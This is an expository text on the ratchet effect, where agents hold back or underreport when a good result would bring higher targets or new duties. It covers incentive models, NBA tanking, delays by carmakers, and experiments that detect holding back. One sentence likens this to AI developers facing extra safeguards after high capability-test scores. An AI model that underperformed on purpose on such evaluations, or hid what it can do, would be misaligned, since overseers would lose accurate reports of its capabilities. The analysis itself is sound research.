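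**The NBA draft.** Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players, and a lottery among weak teams decides who chooses first. Losing on purpose to improve the odds is called "tanking". From 2019 to 2026, each of the three worst teams had a 14 per cent chance of the first pick, while the team in the ninth lottery position had 4.5 per cent. A mediocre team with no hope of a title could therefore roughly triple its chance by finishing among the three worst.

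The league's Board of Governors approved a different system in May 2026 (Hoops Rumors, 2026) by a vote of 29 to 1 (Parker, *NBA Officially Passes new Draft Lottery Changes, Anti-Tanking Rules*). The new rules cover the 2027, 2028 and 2029 drafts. Sixteen teams enter the lottery instead of 14, and it decides all 16 picks. Bolavip's *How does the new anti-tanking Draft Lottery system established by the NBA* explains how many balls each team gets and how far it can fall. Head Topics' *NBA Overhauls Draft Lottery Rules to Curb Tanking and Flatten Odds* gives the resulting odds. The "play-in" in the table is a short tournament for the last playoff places.

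| Finish | Balls per team | First pick | Top-five pick | Lowest possible pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 2 | 5.4% | 28% | 12th |
| Fourth- to tenth-worst records | 3 | 8.1% | 39% | 16th |
| Ninth and tenth seeds in each conference (play-in) | 2 | 5.4% | 28% | 16th |
| Losers of the two games between seventh and eighth seeds (play-in) | 1 | 2.7% | 15% | 16th |

There are 37 balls, so each gives a team a 1 in 37 chance, or 2.7 per cent, of the first pick. Going through the standings one place at a time shows what the rules reward. A team with the sixth-worst record gains nothing by falling to fifth-worst. A team that drops from fourth-worst to third-worst loses a ball, so a team in third-worst place has a reason to win its way out. Its one consolation for staying there is that it cannot pick lower than twelfth.

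The scheme still rewards losing in one case higher in the standings. A team that would finish tenth in its conference and enter the play-in has two lottery balls. Losing enough games to miss the play-in would give it a third and raise its chance of a top-five pick from 28 to 39 per cent. Head Topics thinks teams are unlikely to do this, since they would lose possible playoff bonuses and have to persuade players and coaches to give up a chance at the postseason for a slightly better pick. That seems right for most teams, although a general manager who doubts that his team would survive the play-in may prefer the better pick.

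Under other new rules, a team's pick cannot come first in two consecutive drafts or in the top five in three consecutive drafts. A team that has had top-five picks in the last two drafts therefore cannot get another by losing. According to Bolavip, the league can also fine a team, reduce its odds or move its pick if it catches the team losing on purpose. Amico (2026), in *NBA's new lottery gives teams reason to compete*, thinks the system leaves few reasons to "get clever". The 2026–27 season is the first in which that opinion can be checked.

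A basketball team can't hide a win, so to tank it has to perform worse, usually by resting good players or trading them away. It can exaggerate an injury to justify resting a player. Management generally makes the decision, and the players on the court may be trying as hard as they can.

### Duties and limits that follow from shown ability

A regulator may tighten a standard once somebody shows that a tighter one is achievable. If a firm spends money on a cleaner process and demonstrates it, the regulator may then make that performance compulsory, turning a possible selling point into a cost. The phrases to look for are "best available technology" and "as soon as feasible", along with any duty that begins when a test result or an approval reaches a stated level.

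Cardella and Depew mention that a regulated monopoly may invest less in cutting its costs because it expects the regulator to respond by lowering its price. They also mention that when a large company's headquarters gives fewer resources to divisions that need less, divisions may run less efficiently than they could. Developers of AI models can face a similar choice when a high score on a capability test brings extra safeguards or restrictions.

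Documented cases are hard to find, because a firm that decides not to develop a technology leaves little evidence. California's attempt to clean up car exhausts in the 1960s comes close. A 1960 state law required exhaust-control devices on new cars once a state board had approved at least two. Early in 1964, the American carmakers told the state that they could not fit such devices before the 1967 models. In June the board approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. Within months the carmakers announced that they would have their own systems ready for 1966.

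In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled the same year without admitting to a conspiracy. The sudden change of date in 1964 suggests deliberate delay, but the companies may not have known they could be ready a year sooner until the alternative was buying another firm's device.

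The independent manufacturers had the opposite interest, because approval of their devices created a market for them. Someone designing a duty that begins only once a firm shows it can be met should therefore ask who would profit from showing it. If every firm that could meet the standard would rather not, they can all keep quiet, and the duty may never begin. They gain little by holding back if an outsider would profit from showing that the standard can be met.

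A firm in this position can choose not to develop the technology, or it can develop it and keep the test results to itself. Underreporting is especially attractive when the regulator relies on the industry to say what is possible.

### Caps on bonuses

Suppose the printer company decides that its small payments for extra repairs cost too much, and stops paying for any repair above 8 a day. The cap removes the technician's reason to do a ninth repair. It also means that if she does 10 repairs and logs 8 to protect her target, she no longer gives up two payments. Even a slight chance that the company will use a log of 10 against her is then reason enough to log only 8.

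A maximum payout, such as a commission that stops at 120 per cent of quota, is the clause to look for. It does most harm when the target depends on last year's results. A saleswoman who reaches the maximum in October can gain by holding back work, so she can stop calling on customers. If a customer wants to buy anyway, she can gain by reporting the sale late. She can ask him to sign in January, when the sale will count towards a new bonus and won't raise her next quota.

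Healy's study of managers who moved income between years offers some evidence on caps. Managers whose profits had passed the maximum in their bonus plan tended to choose accounting entries that lowered reported income. In 1995, Robert Holthausen, David Larcker and Richard Sloan also found managers lowering reported income when their bonuses were at the maximum. Healy had also reported that managers too far below the minimum to earn a bonus seemed to lower income further, but the 1995 study did not find this. The evidence on caps is therefore stronger than the evidence on minimums. It does not show that managers wanted to look less able, since moving income to a year when it could count toward a bonus is enough to explain their choices.

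### Checklist

- **Later readers.** Who will see this result after the agent has been paid for it, and what will they decide with it? Include people outside the scheme, such as a regulator or the organisers of the next tournament.
- **New targets.** When a target or rate changes, does the new figure come from the agent's own record? Check trial periods, transfers and job grades as well as the pay rules.
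- **Starting figures.** Does any reward or penalty depend on a change? Find out who records the starting figure and whether the agent knows what it is for.
- **Standings.** Is there any position from which losing brings a better draw, pick or allowance than winning? Work through the final week of the season place by place.
- **Triggers.** Would one strong result bring a new duty or limit, and would anyone profit from producing that result?
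- **Maximum payouts.** At what point do extra results stop earning anything? See whether any of the rules above also applies at that point.
- **Records.** Can the agent do the work and keep it off the record? If so, look for finished work in storage or dated late. If someone else does the counting, look for idle capacity.
- **Advice to newcomers.** What do experienced agents tell new ones about doing too well? They may know of a rate cut that appears in no written rule.

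## Working out how much an agent will hold back

An agent does better by holding back when looking weak will gain her more later than it costs her today. Today's cost, *S*, is the pay she gives up minus the value of the effort she saves. Her later gain is *W* − *A*, where *W* is what the next period is worth to her if the principal thinks she is weak, and *A* is what it is worth if the principal knows she is able. Most people value a dollar next period at a little less than a dollar now. Economists call that value the *discount factor* and write it as δ. Holding back pays when

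*S* < δ(*W* − *A*)

Suppose the company pays the technician $12 for each repair above her target of 8, on top of her fixed bonus for reaching it. A ninth repair in a day takes effort she values at $2.50, and a tenth takes $5.50. If she stops at 8, she gives up $24 in pay and saves $8 in effort, so *S* is $16 a day. If she logs 10 a day all quarter, the company will raise her target to 10, and next quarter she will have to do the same ten repairs without the extra $24. Counting only these two quarters, her later gain from stopping at 8 is $24 a day. Discounting over three months hardly reduces that, so she stops at 8.

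She would do all ten if she thought the company had only a 50% chance of raising the target, or if she planned to leave halfway through next quarter. Either case would cut the later gain to about $12 a day, which is less than she gives up now by holding back.

A bigger bonus would not help much. If the company paid $24 for each extra repair, she would give up $40 a day by stopping at 8, but she would also stand to lose $48 a day once the target rose.

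### When a rule moves the target

Many companies revise targets every period, moving them part of the way towards the last result. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed an enterprise in this position, which must weigh higher rewards now against more ambitious targets later. His model included random shocks and an explicit rule for setting targets. A simple version without the shocks can be worked out in a few lines.

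Each period the agent earns *b* for every unit above the target and loses *b* for every unit below it. The target then moves by a fraction *k* of the gap between the result and the target. If *k* is 0.5, a result 2 units above target raises the next target by 1. The agent discounts the future at an interest rate *r* per period, so the discount factor δ is 1/(1 + *r*).

An extra unit today pays *b* at once. It also raises the next target by *k*, which costs the agent *bk* next period. If her later output stays the same, the increase gradually wears off, because a higher target leaves a smaller gap for the rule to act on. The target is higher by *k*(1 − *k*) in the period after that, then by *k*(1 − *k*)², and so on. In today's money, the total cost is

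*bk*/(1 + *r*) + *bk*(1 − *k*)/(1 + *r*)² + … = *bk*/(*r* + *k*)

Subtracting this from *b* leaves the true value of an extra unit to the agent:

*b* · *r*/(*r* + *k*)

If *r* is 0.10 and *k* is 0.5, that is one sixth of *b*. A $12 bonus then has the same effect on her effort as a $2 bonus would if the target never moved.

This is because the later increases in the target, *k* + *k*(1 − *k*) + …, add up to 1 before discounting, so the agent eventually pays back the whole bonus. The bonus is in effect an interest-free loan, and she gains only from having the money early. The table gives the share of the bonus that she effectively keeps.

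| Interest rate per period | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.25 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.02 | 17% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| *r* = 0.05 | 33% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| *r* = 0.10 | 50% | 29% | 17% | 9% |
| *r* = 0.25 | 71% | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| *r* = 0.50 | 83% | 67% | 50% | 33% |

Patient agents therefore hold back most, which is awkward for an employer that prefers people who plan to stay.

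To turn the share into a number of repairs, the company needs to know how quickly the work becomes tiring. Suppose it reviews the target once a year, *r* is 0.10, the eighth repair takes effort worth $1 and an eleventh would take $13. If the target never moved, the technician would do 10 repairs for the $12 bonus. At *k* = 0.1 the bonus is effectively worth $6, and she still does 10. At *k* = 0.25 it is worth $3.43 and she does 9, and at *k* = 0.5 she does 8. If the tenth repair had taken effort worth only $1.50 and the ninth less, she would have done 10 in every case.

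If the company moved the target by half the gap every quarter instead of every year, the technician would keep less than 5 per cent of the bonus, or about 55 cents of the $12, at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year (about 2.4 per cent a quarter). A manager who reviews more often to get more up-to-date targets might not expect such a large effect.

**How long the agent stays.** If she has a 20 per cent chance of leaving before each yearly review, she values the future as if *r* were 0.375. She then keeps 43 per cent of the bonus and does 9 repairs a day instead of 8. If she instead has a fixed retirement date, by the same calculation she does 8 a day until four years before it, then 9 a day for two years and 10 a day for the last two.

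The rule above lowers the target after a poor result, but a real ratchet may never lower it. Suppose the technician has one exceptionally good year and never beats her target again. Each extra unit that year permanently raises the target by *k*, which costs her *bk*/*r* in today's money. At *r* = 0.10 and *k* = 0.5, that is five times the bonus for the unit, so she should refuse to produce it even if it took no effort. The Soviet director who stopped at 105 per cent of plan may have reasoned this way.

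### When the principal learns who is able

The formula assumes that the company mechanically follows a known rule. The technician could be worse off if the company instead works out her ability from her log and offers her the least she would accept.

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, modelled this with a planner and a firm that knows whether its own productivity is high or low. The planner sets a payment scheme, watches what the firm produces, and then sets a new scheme for a second and final period. It cannot commit to ignoring what it learns. They suggest that planners rarely make such a commitment because firms may not believe the promise, a new planner may not feel obliged to keep a predecessor's word, and a plan covering every contingency would be expensive to write. They also give the example of an efficient typist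 who is soon overloaded with work.

Such a model is solved backwards, starting from the end. In the earlier example, an able technician makes 10 repairs a day at $6 of effort each, and a less able one makes 8 at $9 each. If the company concludes from last year's log that a technician is able, it offers her $60 a day for 10 repairs. That only covers her effort, but the company has no reason to offer more, because the relationship is about to end and it has nothing left to learn. If it concludes that she is less able, it offers $72 a day for 8 repairs. An able technician who has misled the company puts in only $48 of effort for those repairs, so she clears $24 a day. She now gets this information rent only if she has kept her ability secret.

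A less able technician makes no net gain in the second year whatever the company believes, so she has no reason to influence its opinion. She does whatever pays best in the first year. An able technician has to decide whether to copy her.

That decision depends on how many other able technicians are copying too. When the company knows that many of them are keeping their logs low to hide their ability, it may reduce everyone's workload in the low-paid job to save on rents. At 4 repairs a day, an able technician in that job would clear only $12. The gain from hiding therefore lies between $12, when all able technicians hide, and $24, when a low log convinces the company that a technician has low ability. With δ at 0.9, these gains are worth $10.80 and $21.60 in the first year's money.

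| Cost of imitating a less able colleague this year | What able technicians do | What the company can infer from a low log |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10.80 a day | All hold back (pooling) | Nothing new |
| Between $10.80 and $21.60 | Some hold back | She is more likely to be less able |
| $21.60 or more | None hold back | She is less able |

In the middle row, hiding would not be worth the cost if every able technician did it, so some of them show their ability. A low log is then stronger evidence of low ability, and the gain to those still hiding rises until it equals the cost. Freixas and colleagues prove that any first-period bonus leads to exactly one of these outcomes.

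A higher bonus usually makes it more expensive for an able agent to imitate a less able one, because the able agent gives up more pay by producing less. When it does, Freixas and colleagues find that the planner should set a first-period bonus at least as high as it would if there were no second period. But if agents care a lot about the future and differ little in ability, the planner does better to let them pool, since telling them apart would cost a lot and gain it very little.

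### Why some holding back always pays

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) lets efficiency take any value within a range, which is more realistic than assuming two types. In the model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees what the project cost but not how hard the firm tried to keep the cost down. Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period payment scheme, however generous, can make every type of firm reveal how efficient it is.

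The proof relies on very small amounts of holding back. Suppose that under the company's current scheme the technician does best this year by averaging exactly 10 repairs a day. The last bit of work before 10 earns her barely more than the effort is worth to her, so a small shortfall of *x* repairs costs her very little, say $5*x*². If the company then takes her for someone slightly less able, she gains next year in proportion to the shortfall, say $3*x* in today's money. A shortfall of a tenth of a repair costs her 5 cents and gains her 30 cents, and she does best with a shortfall of 0.3. A different scheme would change these numbers, but near her best output the cost of a small enough shortfall would still be tiny compared with the gain.

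The result depends on an agent being able to imitate someone just slightly less able. Laffont and Tirole agree that a principal can separate types of agent when there are only a few, spaced well apart. As the gaps between types narrow, the principal has to demand ever more extreme results to separate them.

A scheme with a few broad grades may reveal more than one with many fine grades. Laffont and Tirole consider a version of the model in which each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last by a constant amount, and agents sort themselves into ordered groups. They calculate that the groups' results must differ by at least the discount factor divided by that amount. If the company offers grades closer together than this, agents will not sort themselves neatly between them.

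When the principal starts out fairly sure of the agents' ability, its best scheme in this model is either close to a single target for everyone or a complicated pattern in which very different types still produce the same result. That doesn't necessarily mean that people work less on average. Laffont and Tirole work out a case in which average effort, measured by how tiring the last bit of it is, stays the same as it would be if the principal could commit. The efficient firms take it easy, but the regulator limits this by setting a high common target, which the least efficient firms have to work very hard to meet. A company that sees identical logs and concludes that all its agents are coasting could be quite wrong about some of those agents.

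A relationship longer than the two periods in these models may not build trust. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025), in *Turning the Ratchet*, cite a 2020 result by Gerardi and Maestri for a principal and agent who deal with each other indefinitely. If both are very patient and less able agents are not too rare, pooling is the only outcome.

The agent need not start with any private information. In *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, Bhaskar considers a principal and an agent who are equally unsure how hard the job is. If the agent secretly slacks off, the principal sees a poor result, concludes that the job is hard, and offers easier terms. The agent knows she slacked off, so she now knows more than the principal about how hard the job is. For example, when a company introduces a new printer model, neither the managers nor the technicians know at first how many repairs a day are reasonable.

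### Paying able agents to reveal themselves early

An able technician who expects to lose $24 a day next year will reveal her ability this year if the company compensates her for the loss. The company would usually pay her $84 a day for 10 repairs, including this year's rent. Next year's lost rent is worth $21.60 a day to her now. The company would have to offer her $105.60 a day this year, and could then cut her pay to $60 a day next year.

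But the less able technician could accept the offer too. Ten repairs a day would cost her $90 in effort, so she would clear $15.60 a day. Next year the company, now convinced that she is able, would offer her $60 for work that costs her $90, and she would resign. Ekmekci and colleagues call this the "take-the-money-and-run" strategy. Laffont and Tirole's model has the same problem, because the agent there can quit at any time. When agents can do this, the principal has to guard against weak agents pretending to be able, as well as able agents pretending to be weak.

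The company can try to make the early payment unattractive to the less able technician, but its options are poor:

- It could demand more work for the money. Each extra repair costs her $3 more than it costs the able technician, so enough of them would put her off. With these numbers the company would have to ask for 16 repairs a day, and the able technician can manage only 10.
- It could shrink the low-paid job this year. If that job involved only 2 repairs a day, an able technician would clear only $6 by taking it. The company could then offer $87.60 for 10 repairs, which is less than they would cost the less able technician, but it would lose 6 of her usual 8 repairs a day.
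- It could do without the less able technician for the first year. Freixas and colleagues show that this can be a planner's best policy even when it would want both types working if there were only one period.
- It could pay the compensation in instalments over several years, so that nobody could collect it all and leave. The able technician would then have to trust the company to keep paying after it had learned her ability, which was the problem it started with.

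A company that could commit would avoid all this. Laffont and Tirole point out that its best plan would be to offer the one-period scheme twice, ignoring what it learned in between. The able technician would earn $84 a day in both years, worth $159.60 in the first year's money. Under the early-payment scheme she would earn $105.60 and then $60, which is worth the same. Commitment would save the company nothing on her, but no single year's pay would be high enough to tempt her less able colleague.

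An agent still has reason to hide good news if the contract cuts pay after good news, even when the firm can commit to that contract in advance. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) studies a firm that can commit to any contract and hires a scientist to develop a drug that may or may not work. A scientist who has seen no promising results doubts that the drug will succeed, so only a large success bonus will keep him working. One who has privately seen a promising result would work for a smaller bonus, and the firm would like to offer him one. But if reporting the result lowered his bonus, he would hide it and keep working for the larger one. To get him to report it, the firm must leave him as well off as he would be by hiding it. Li shows that the firm loses nothing by setting bonuses by date alone, regardless of what the scientist reports.

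### When outsiders see the results

So far we have assumed that only the agent's current employer sees her results, and that it will use a good one against her. But other employers might respond to the same result by making her a better offer. Economists call the resulting incentive *career concerns*. In Bengt Holmström's 1982 model, an agent works harder than her current pay would justify because potential employers can see how she performs. Laffont and Tirole contrast his agent, who tries to prove that she is efficient, with their own, who may try to prove that she is inefficient.

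They trace the difference to three assumptions. In Holmström's model, the agent knows no more about her own ability than employers do, her pay can't depend directly on this period's result, and employers compete for her, so her next wage depends on what she has done before. In Laffont and Tirole's model, by contrast, nothing she does in the first period affects what she could earn elsewhere in the second.

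The general condition covers both forces if *A* includes outside offers. Suppose a rival company will pay $80 a day for 10 repairs to any technician it knows to be able. The able technician would clear $20 a day there, so her own company must leave her at least that much to keep her. She would still get $24 if she passed for less able. Hiding her ability would therefore gain her only $4 a day later, or $3.60 in today's money, and the company can persuade her to do 10 repairs this year for $87.60 instead of $105.60. The less able technician would lose money on that offer, so the problem of people taking the money and leaving also disappears.

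If the rival paid $90, the able technician would clear $30 there, so she would rather be known as able. She would show her full ability this year for as little as $78.60 a day. A better outside offer might lead her to work too hard. According to Charness and colleagues, models of career concerns can predict more effort early in a career than is good for society, which ratchet models cannot.

For these forces to work, outsiders usually have to see the results. A technician whose log stays in a drawer can look weak to her employer without hurting her reputation elsewhere. If the company publishes a monthly ranking that recruiters read, stopping at 8 hurts her reputation every month. Workers whose skills are useful to only one employer gain little from publicity. The same is true of people close to retirement, though they also have less reason to keep future targets low. Even when results are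 private, workers may hold back less if they can easily change jobs, as Charness and colleagues found when they introduced competition into a laboratory labour market.

### Whether people reason this way

All these calculations assume that the agent predicts how the principal will respond to a good result. Workers on piece rates in the 1920s and 1930s plainly did, but many of them had already suffered a rate cut. The experimental evidence is more mixed.

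Charness and colleagues describe an early experiment from 1998, in which Chaudhuri had pairs of people play principal and agent for two periods. Each agent was one of two types, and the principal could not observe which. Most agents revealed their type in the first period, even though the principal could then use it against them. The principals were often just as naive and did not exploit what they had learned. Charness and colleagues suggest that the game may have been too complicated, and that its abstract description gave players little help in learning it. But if principals do not exploit what they learn, agents lose little by revealing their ability.

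In 1999 Cooper, Kagel, Lo and Gu made the situation easier to recognise by telling players they were central planners or managers of firms, and by recruiting Chinese managers as well as students. The stakes were high relative to what the players normally earned. They also reduced the game to the two decisions that matter for the ratchet effect: the manager's output in the first period and the planner's choice of payment scheme in the second. This time players did hold back, but they took a while to learn what would happen if they revealed their type. Both managers and students behaved this way, so the result probably has some bearing on real firms, though managers in China may have been unusually familiar with planners.

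The two experiments differ in several ways, so they don't establish which change made people hold back. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, tested the effect of complexity directly, partly in a real workplace. They worked with a company whose employees assemble customers' orders in a warehouse. The company measured each worker's speed against a target rate and based bonuses on the comparison. For some workers, chosen at random, current speed also affected future target rates, so working fast now would make later bonuses harder to earn.

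The main trial covered 1,294 new recruits. After allowing for impatience, pride in the work and fear of dismissal, Abeler and colleagues estimated that fully rational workers would slow down by at least 5.5 per cent. The recruits slowed down by 0.1 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Those who had had the most time to learn, or who stood to lose the most from a higher target rate, still slowed down by only about 0.5 per cent. Indifference to money does not easily explain this, because output had risen by 12.5 per cent when the company first added bonuses with fixed target rates to an hourly wage.

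A second trial, with 1,447 workers, lasted ten months and gave them more chance to learn from one another. They slowed down by 1.0 per cent. The slowdown grew a little over the months, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Abeler and colleagues then gave workers from the same warehouse an online task, in which nobody could be fired for going slowly. Some got the warehouse scheme. Others got a simplified one that still rewarded holding back but differed in three ways:

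- It stated the effect on future earnings openly, where the warehouse scheme described only a change in the target rate.
- Working fast no longer changed how much each later unit of output would earn, so the best speed was easier to work out.
- It left out the random variation in the scheme's numbers that occurs in practice and can distract people.

Workers under the simplified scheme held back about as much as a fully rational worker would, while those under the warehouse scheme hardly held back at all. When Abeler and colleagues asked for the best way to approach the task, 44 per cent of the first group mentioned the effect on later earnings, compared with 19 per cent of the second. A separate experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, tested the three features one at a time and found that each made people act more as though the ratchet did not exist.

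The people who saw through even the complicated version tended to score well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions that have a tempting wrong answer. Other measures of mental ability did not consistently predict who would hold back. The workers who recognised the ratchet online had also slowed down more in the warehouse, so misunderstanding probably explains the warehouse results too.

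The warehouse employees therefore worked harder than the scheme made worthwhile for them. Abeler and colleagues calculate that this increased overall efficiency and the company's profits, and that it could even leave workers better off, given the different terms the company would have offered to people who understood the scheme. That last conclusion depends on the assumptions in their model. They also estimate that the effect of understanding on behaviour is far from proportional, so obscuring the terms only slightly can change behaviour a great deal. By the same reasoning, an employer who relied on the confusion would be taking a risk. Extra understanding may make little difference until people understand the scheme almost completely, and then output could fall quite suddenly, perhaps after a single experienced colleague explained the scheme plainly.

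The theoretical figure is therefore best treated as a prediction of how much people will hold back once they understand the scheme. It will probably be close for a rule someone can explain in one sentence, such as "they'll raise your target if you beat it", and too high for a new and complicated one.

Senior managers presumably understand their own targets, but they may not lose much when those targets rise. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer used nine annual surveys, from 2011 to 2019, to ask managers and executives how large their targets were and how difficult they found them. They found that companies raised targets after a good year, but managers who had done well found their next target easier to reach. This was especially true where managers knew more than their superiors about future performance, and where long-term promises were more credible. A higher target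 makes the agent worse off only if it rises faster than her ability to meet it. A company that estimated *k* from its records of past targets alone would therefore overstate how much these managers had to lose from a good year.

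## Testing whether agents are holding back

A log of 8 repairs doesn't show whether the technician is holding back, because the company can't see how many she could have done, so it needs indirect evidence. It can compare her with similar people who have no reason to hide their ability, or change how much people gain by hiding it and see whether output changes. If it can't run an experiment, it can search its records for patterns that would be hard to explain unless people were holding back. If it gives people multiple-choice tests, it can look for scores too low to be explained by ignorance.

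### Comparing with people who have nothing to hide

Cardella and Depew recruited people through a business college at Texas Tech University and paid them to stuff and seal fundraising letters for the university's alumni association, which actually mailed them. Each person worked behind a partition for two ten-minute periods, and an experimenter privately counted the finished letters after each one. Cardella and Depew told participants they could work at their own pace.

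To measure how many letters people could finish when they had no reason to hold back, Cardella and Depew paid 42 people 20 cents a letter in both periods, whatever they produced. They averaged 34.6 letters in the first period, with individual totals from 17 to 54. Another 45 people also started at 20 cents, but anyone who finished more than 29 letters in the first period would get only 10 cents a letter in the second. Judging by the first group, about three quarters of these 45 people could have finished more than 29.

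The limit had to be high enough that even the fastest worker would earn more by keeping to it, since she gave up the most by stopping early. In the comparison group, the highest totals were 54 letters in the first period and 63 in the second. A worker that fast who stopped at 29 in the first period and then worked at full speed in the second would earn 29 × $0.20 + 63 × $0.20 = $18.40. Working at full speed in both periods would earn her 54 × $0.20 + 63 × $0.10 = $17.10. For a worker of average speed the gap is wider, about $14.70 against $11.40.

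The 45 people who faced the limit averaged 29.4 letters, 15 per cent fewer than the 42 in the comparison group. Sixteen of the 45 stopped at 28 or 29, compared with one person in the comparison group. Nine of the 16 stopped at 28, perhaps in case they had misunderstood the rule.

Employers often judge a workforce as a whole, so Cardella and Depew also tested a group limit. Seven people worked in the same room, and if four or more of them finished more than 29 letters, the pay rate for all seven would drop to 10 cents. One or two people in each group would probably finish fewer than 30 anyway, so only two or three others had to slow down. But each person would earn the most if somebody else slowed down instead, and nearly everyone worked at full speed.

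In another version, the seven people had three minutes to talk beforehand while the experimenter left the room. Talking did not change the payments, and nobody could find out afterwards who had broken an agreement. About half still kept to the limit.

| Condition | People | Average letters, first period | 29 or fewer | Exactly 28 or 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 42 | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
| Individual limit | 45 | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
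| Group limit, no talking | 42 | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| Group limit after talking | 49 | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

The evidence on talking is weaker than the evidence on the individual limit. People who have just discussed a plan don't act independently, so the 49 people provide only seven independent observations, one per group. The difference in average output between these groups and the comparison sessions could be due to chance, although the difference in median output probably isn't. The rule also made an agreement fairly easy, because a group needed only four people at or below 29. A limit on total output might have been harder to coordinate.

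People who had faced the individual limit also finished fewer letters in the second period, averaging 39.8 against 44.6 in the comparison group. Some of them were by then earning only 10 cents a letter. To test how much the lower pay mattered, Cardella and Depew paid 51 more people 20 cents a letter in the first period and 10 cents in the second, regardless of output. This group averaged 43.6 letters in the second period, so lower pay explains little of the drop. Cardella and Depew attribute a fall of at least 9 per cent to lost practice. Some people may also have settled into a slow pace and kept to it, as Taylor thought his machine operators had. The fastest workers could lose more from lost practice than they gained by holding back. The one in the example gained $1.30 by stopping at 29, but she would lose more than that if having practised less made her finish 7 fewer letters in the second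 period.

An experiment like this shows how much a group holds back, but usually not who does it. About a quarter of the people under the individual limit would have finished 29 or fewer letters anyway. Subtracting them from everyone who finished 29 or fewer leaves roughly 47 in every 100 people who held back, or about six in ten of those who could have finished more than 29. Someone who finished 24 letters may have held back or may have finished no more than 29 even without the limit.

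These workers also knew exactly where the limit was and what would happen if they passed it, which employers seldom announce. Cardella and Depew reply that workers on piece rates often learned from experience how far their earnings could exceed an ordinary day's wage before the company cut the rate. That is plausible for an old factory with stable jobs, but less so for the warehouse recruits described earlier, who barely reacted to a complicated scheme.

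The printer company could copy the design by choosing half its technicians at random and promising them in writing that their targets will stay at 8 for two years. If they then logged 10 a day while their colleagues still logged 8, the colleagues would very probably be holding back. If both groups kept logging 8, the company would learn less, because the technicians might not believe the promise.

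The test would also have to count the working printers. Once a technician's target is fixed, she can report more repairs without risking a higher target, whether or not the repairs are real. If her log then rises from 8 repairs to 10 and her customers have 10 working printers, she was holding back before. If they have only 8, she is manipulating the rule by padding her log.

### Changing the stakes in a working firm

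Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, tested for downplaying among people doing their usual jobs. They worked with a firm that pays workers for each tree they plant. Steep or rocky ground slows planters down, so the manager normally inspects each block of land, sets a rate for it and keeps that rate until the block is finished.

In June 2010, the manager told the planters he had not had time to inspect two new blocks. He said they would start at 16 cents a tree, the rate they had earned on similar land shortly before. After two or three days he would check their output, and if it was lower than on the earlier land, he would raise the rate, including for trees already planted. In fact, he had matched each new block with an earlier one that was just as easy to plant. The planters didn't know they were in an experiment. When output fell, he raised the rate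 to 20 cents.

| | Small block | Large block |
|---|---|---|
| Planters | 15 | 8 |
| Days the planters expected to spend there | 5 | 10 |
| Trees per planter per day on the earlier land | 1,667 | 1,821 |
| Trees per planter per day during the trial | 1,566 | 1,246 |
| Trees per planter per day after the trial | 1,910 | 1,650 |
| Change from the earlier land to the trial | −6% | −32% |
| The same change after allowing for weather | −16% | −31% |

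Holding back paid well on the large block. Even counting the back pay, each planter earned about $42 a day less during the three-day trial than on the earlier land. After the trial, each earned about $39 a day more than on the earlier land, while planting fewer trees. The planters expected to have seven days left when the trial ended, though they could not have known how large the increase would be.

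Bellemare and Shearer report a fall of 39.6 per cent on the large block, but they divide by the starting value in their statistical model, which is well below the planters' actual average. Measured against that average, the fall is 31 per cent. The figure for the small block is less reliable. Without a correction for weather, the fall there is small enough to be due to chance, and the correction relies on only eight days of planting to separate the effects of heat, cold and rain from the effect of the trial.

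The planters held back less on the small block, where they had less time to enjoy a higher rate. The theory predicts this, and Bellemare and Shearer take it as a sign that moving workers between jobs reduces holding back. But the crew on the small block was also almost twice as large, which would have made it harder to agree on a slower pace. Output there fell mainly on the second day of the trial, after the planters had an evening to talk. This fits what Cardella and Depew found when they let people talk.

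On the large block, the planters kept their output below its earlier level even after the trial ended, when they had nothing left to gain by holding back. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that a sudden recovery might have revealed that they had been holding back, or that they eased off once they were earning enough. An employer who removes a reason for downplaying and checks the results a week later could therefore miss most of the change.

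The test depends on the manager's judgment that the blocks were equally easy. The planters also worked the blocks at different times, so anything else that changed in between would affect the comparison. The trial required the manager to mislead his workers, and if they had found out, they might reasonably have been less willing to trust his next promise about rates.

An employer can also test for rule manipulation by raising the reward and checking whether the outcome it wants rises along with the measure. Cardella and Depew chose letters partly because sealed envelopes vary little in quality, whereas workers on piece rates elsewhere have traded quality for quantity. If a higher rate per tree brought more trees but an inspector found more of them badly planted, part of the gain would be false. To test for downplaying, the employer instead reduces what workers can gain from a weak result,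 and expects more trees of the same quality if they had been holding back.

### Searching existing records

When a company changes its own rules, its records can serve as a rough experiment. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, studied CCU, the largest drinks company in Chile. Before August 2016, supervisors in about half of its sales units set each salesperson's monthly goals as they saw fit. Some raised the goal sharply after a good month, while others hardly did. In a reorganisation, the company then moved these units to a formula it already used elsewhere:

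Goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales in the same month last year

The weights add up to 1, so each extra case of beer sold raises later goals by one case in total. This ratchet is strong, but it was milder than the ones some supervisors had been using and harsher than others. Bojilov and colleagues compared the change in sales between the teams of these two groups of supervisors. Reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between supervisors, raised sales by 19 per cent on average. Going from no ratcheting to some reduced sales twice as much as going from an average amount to a lot.

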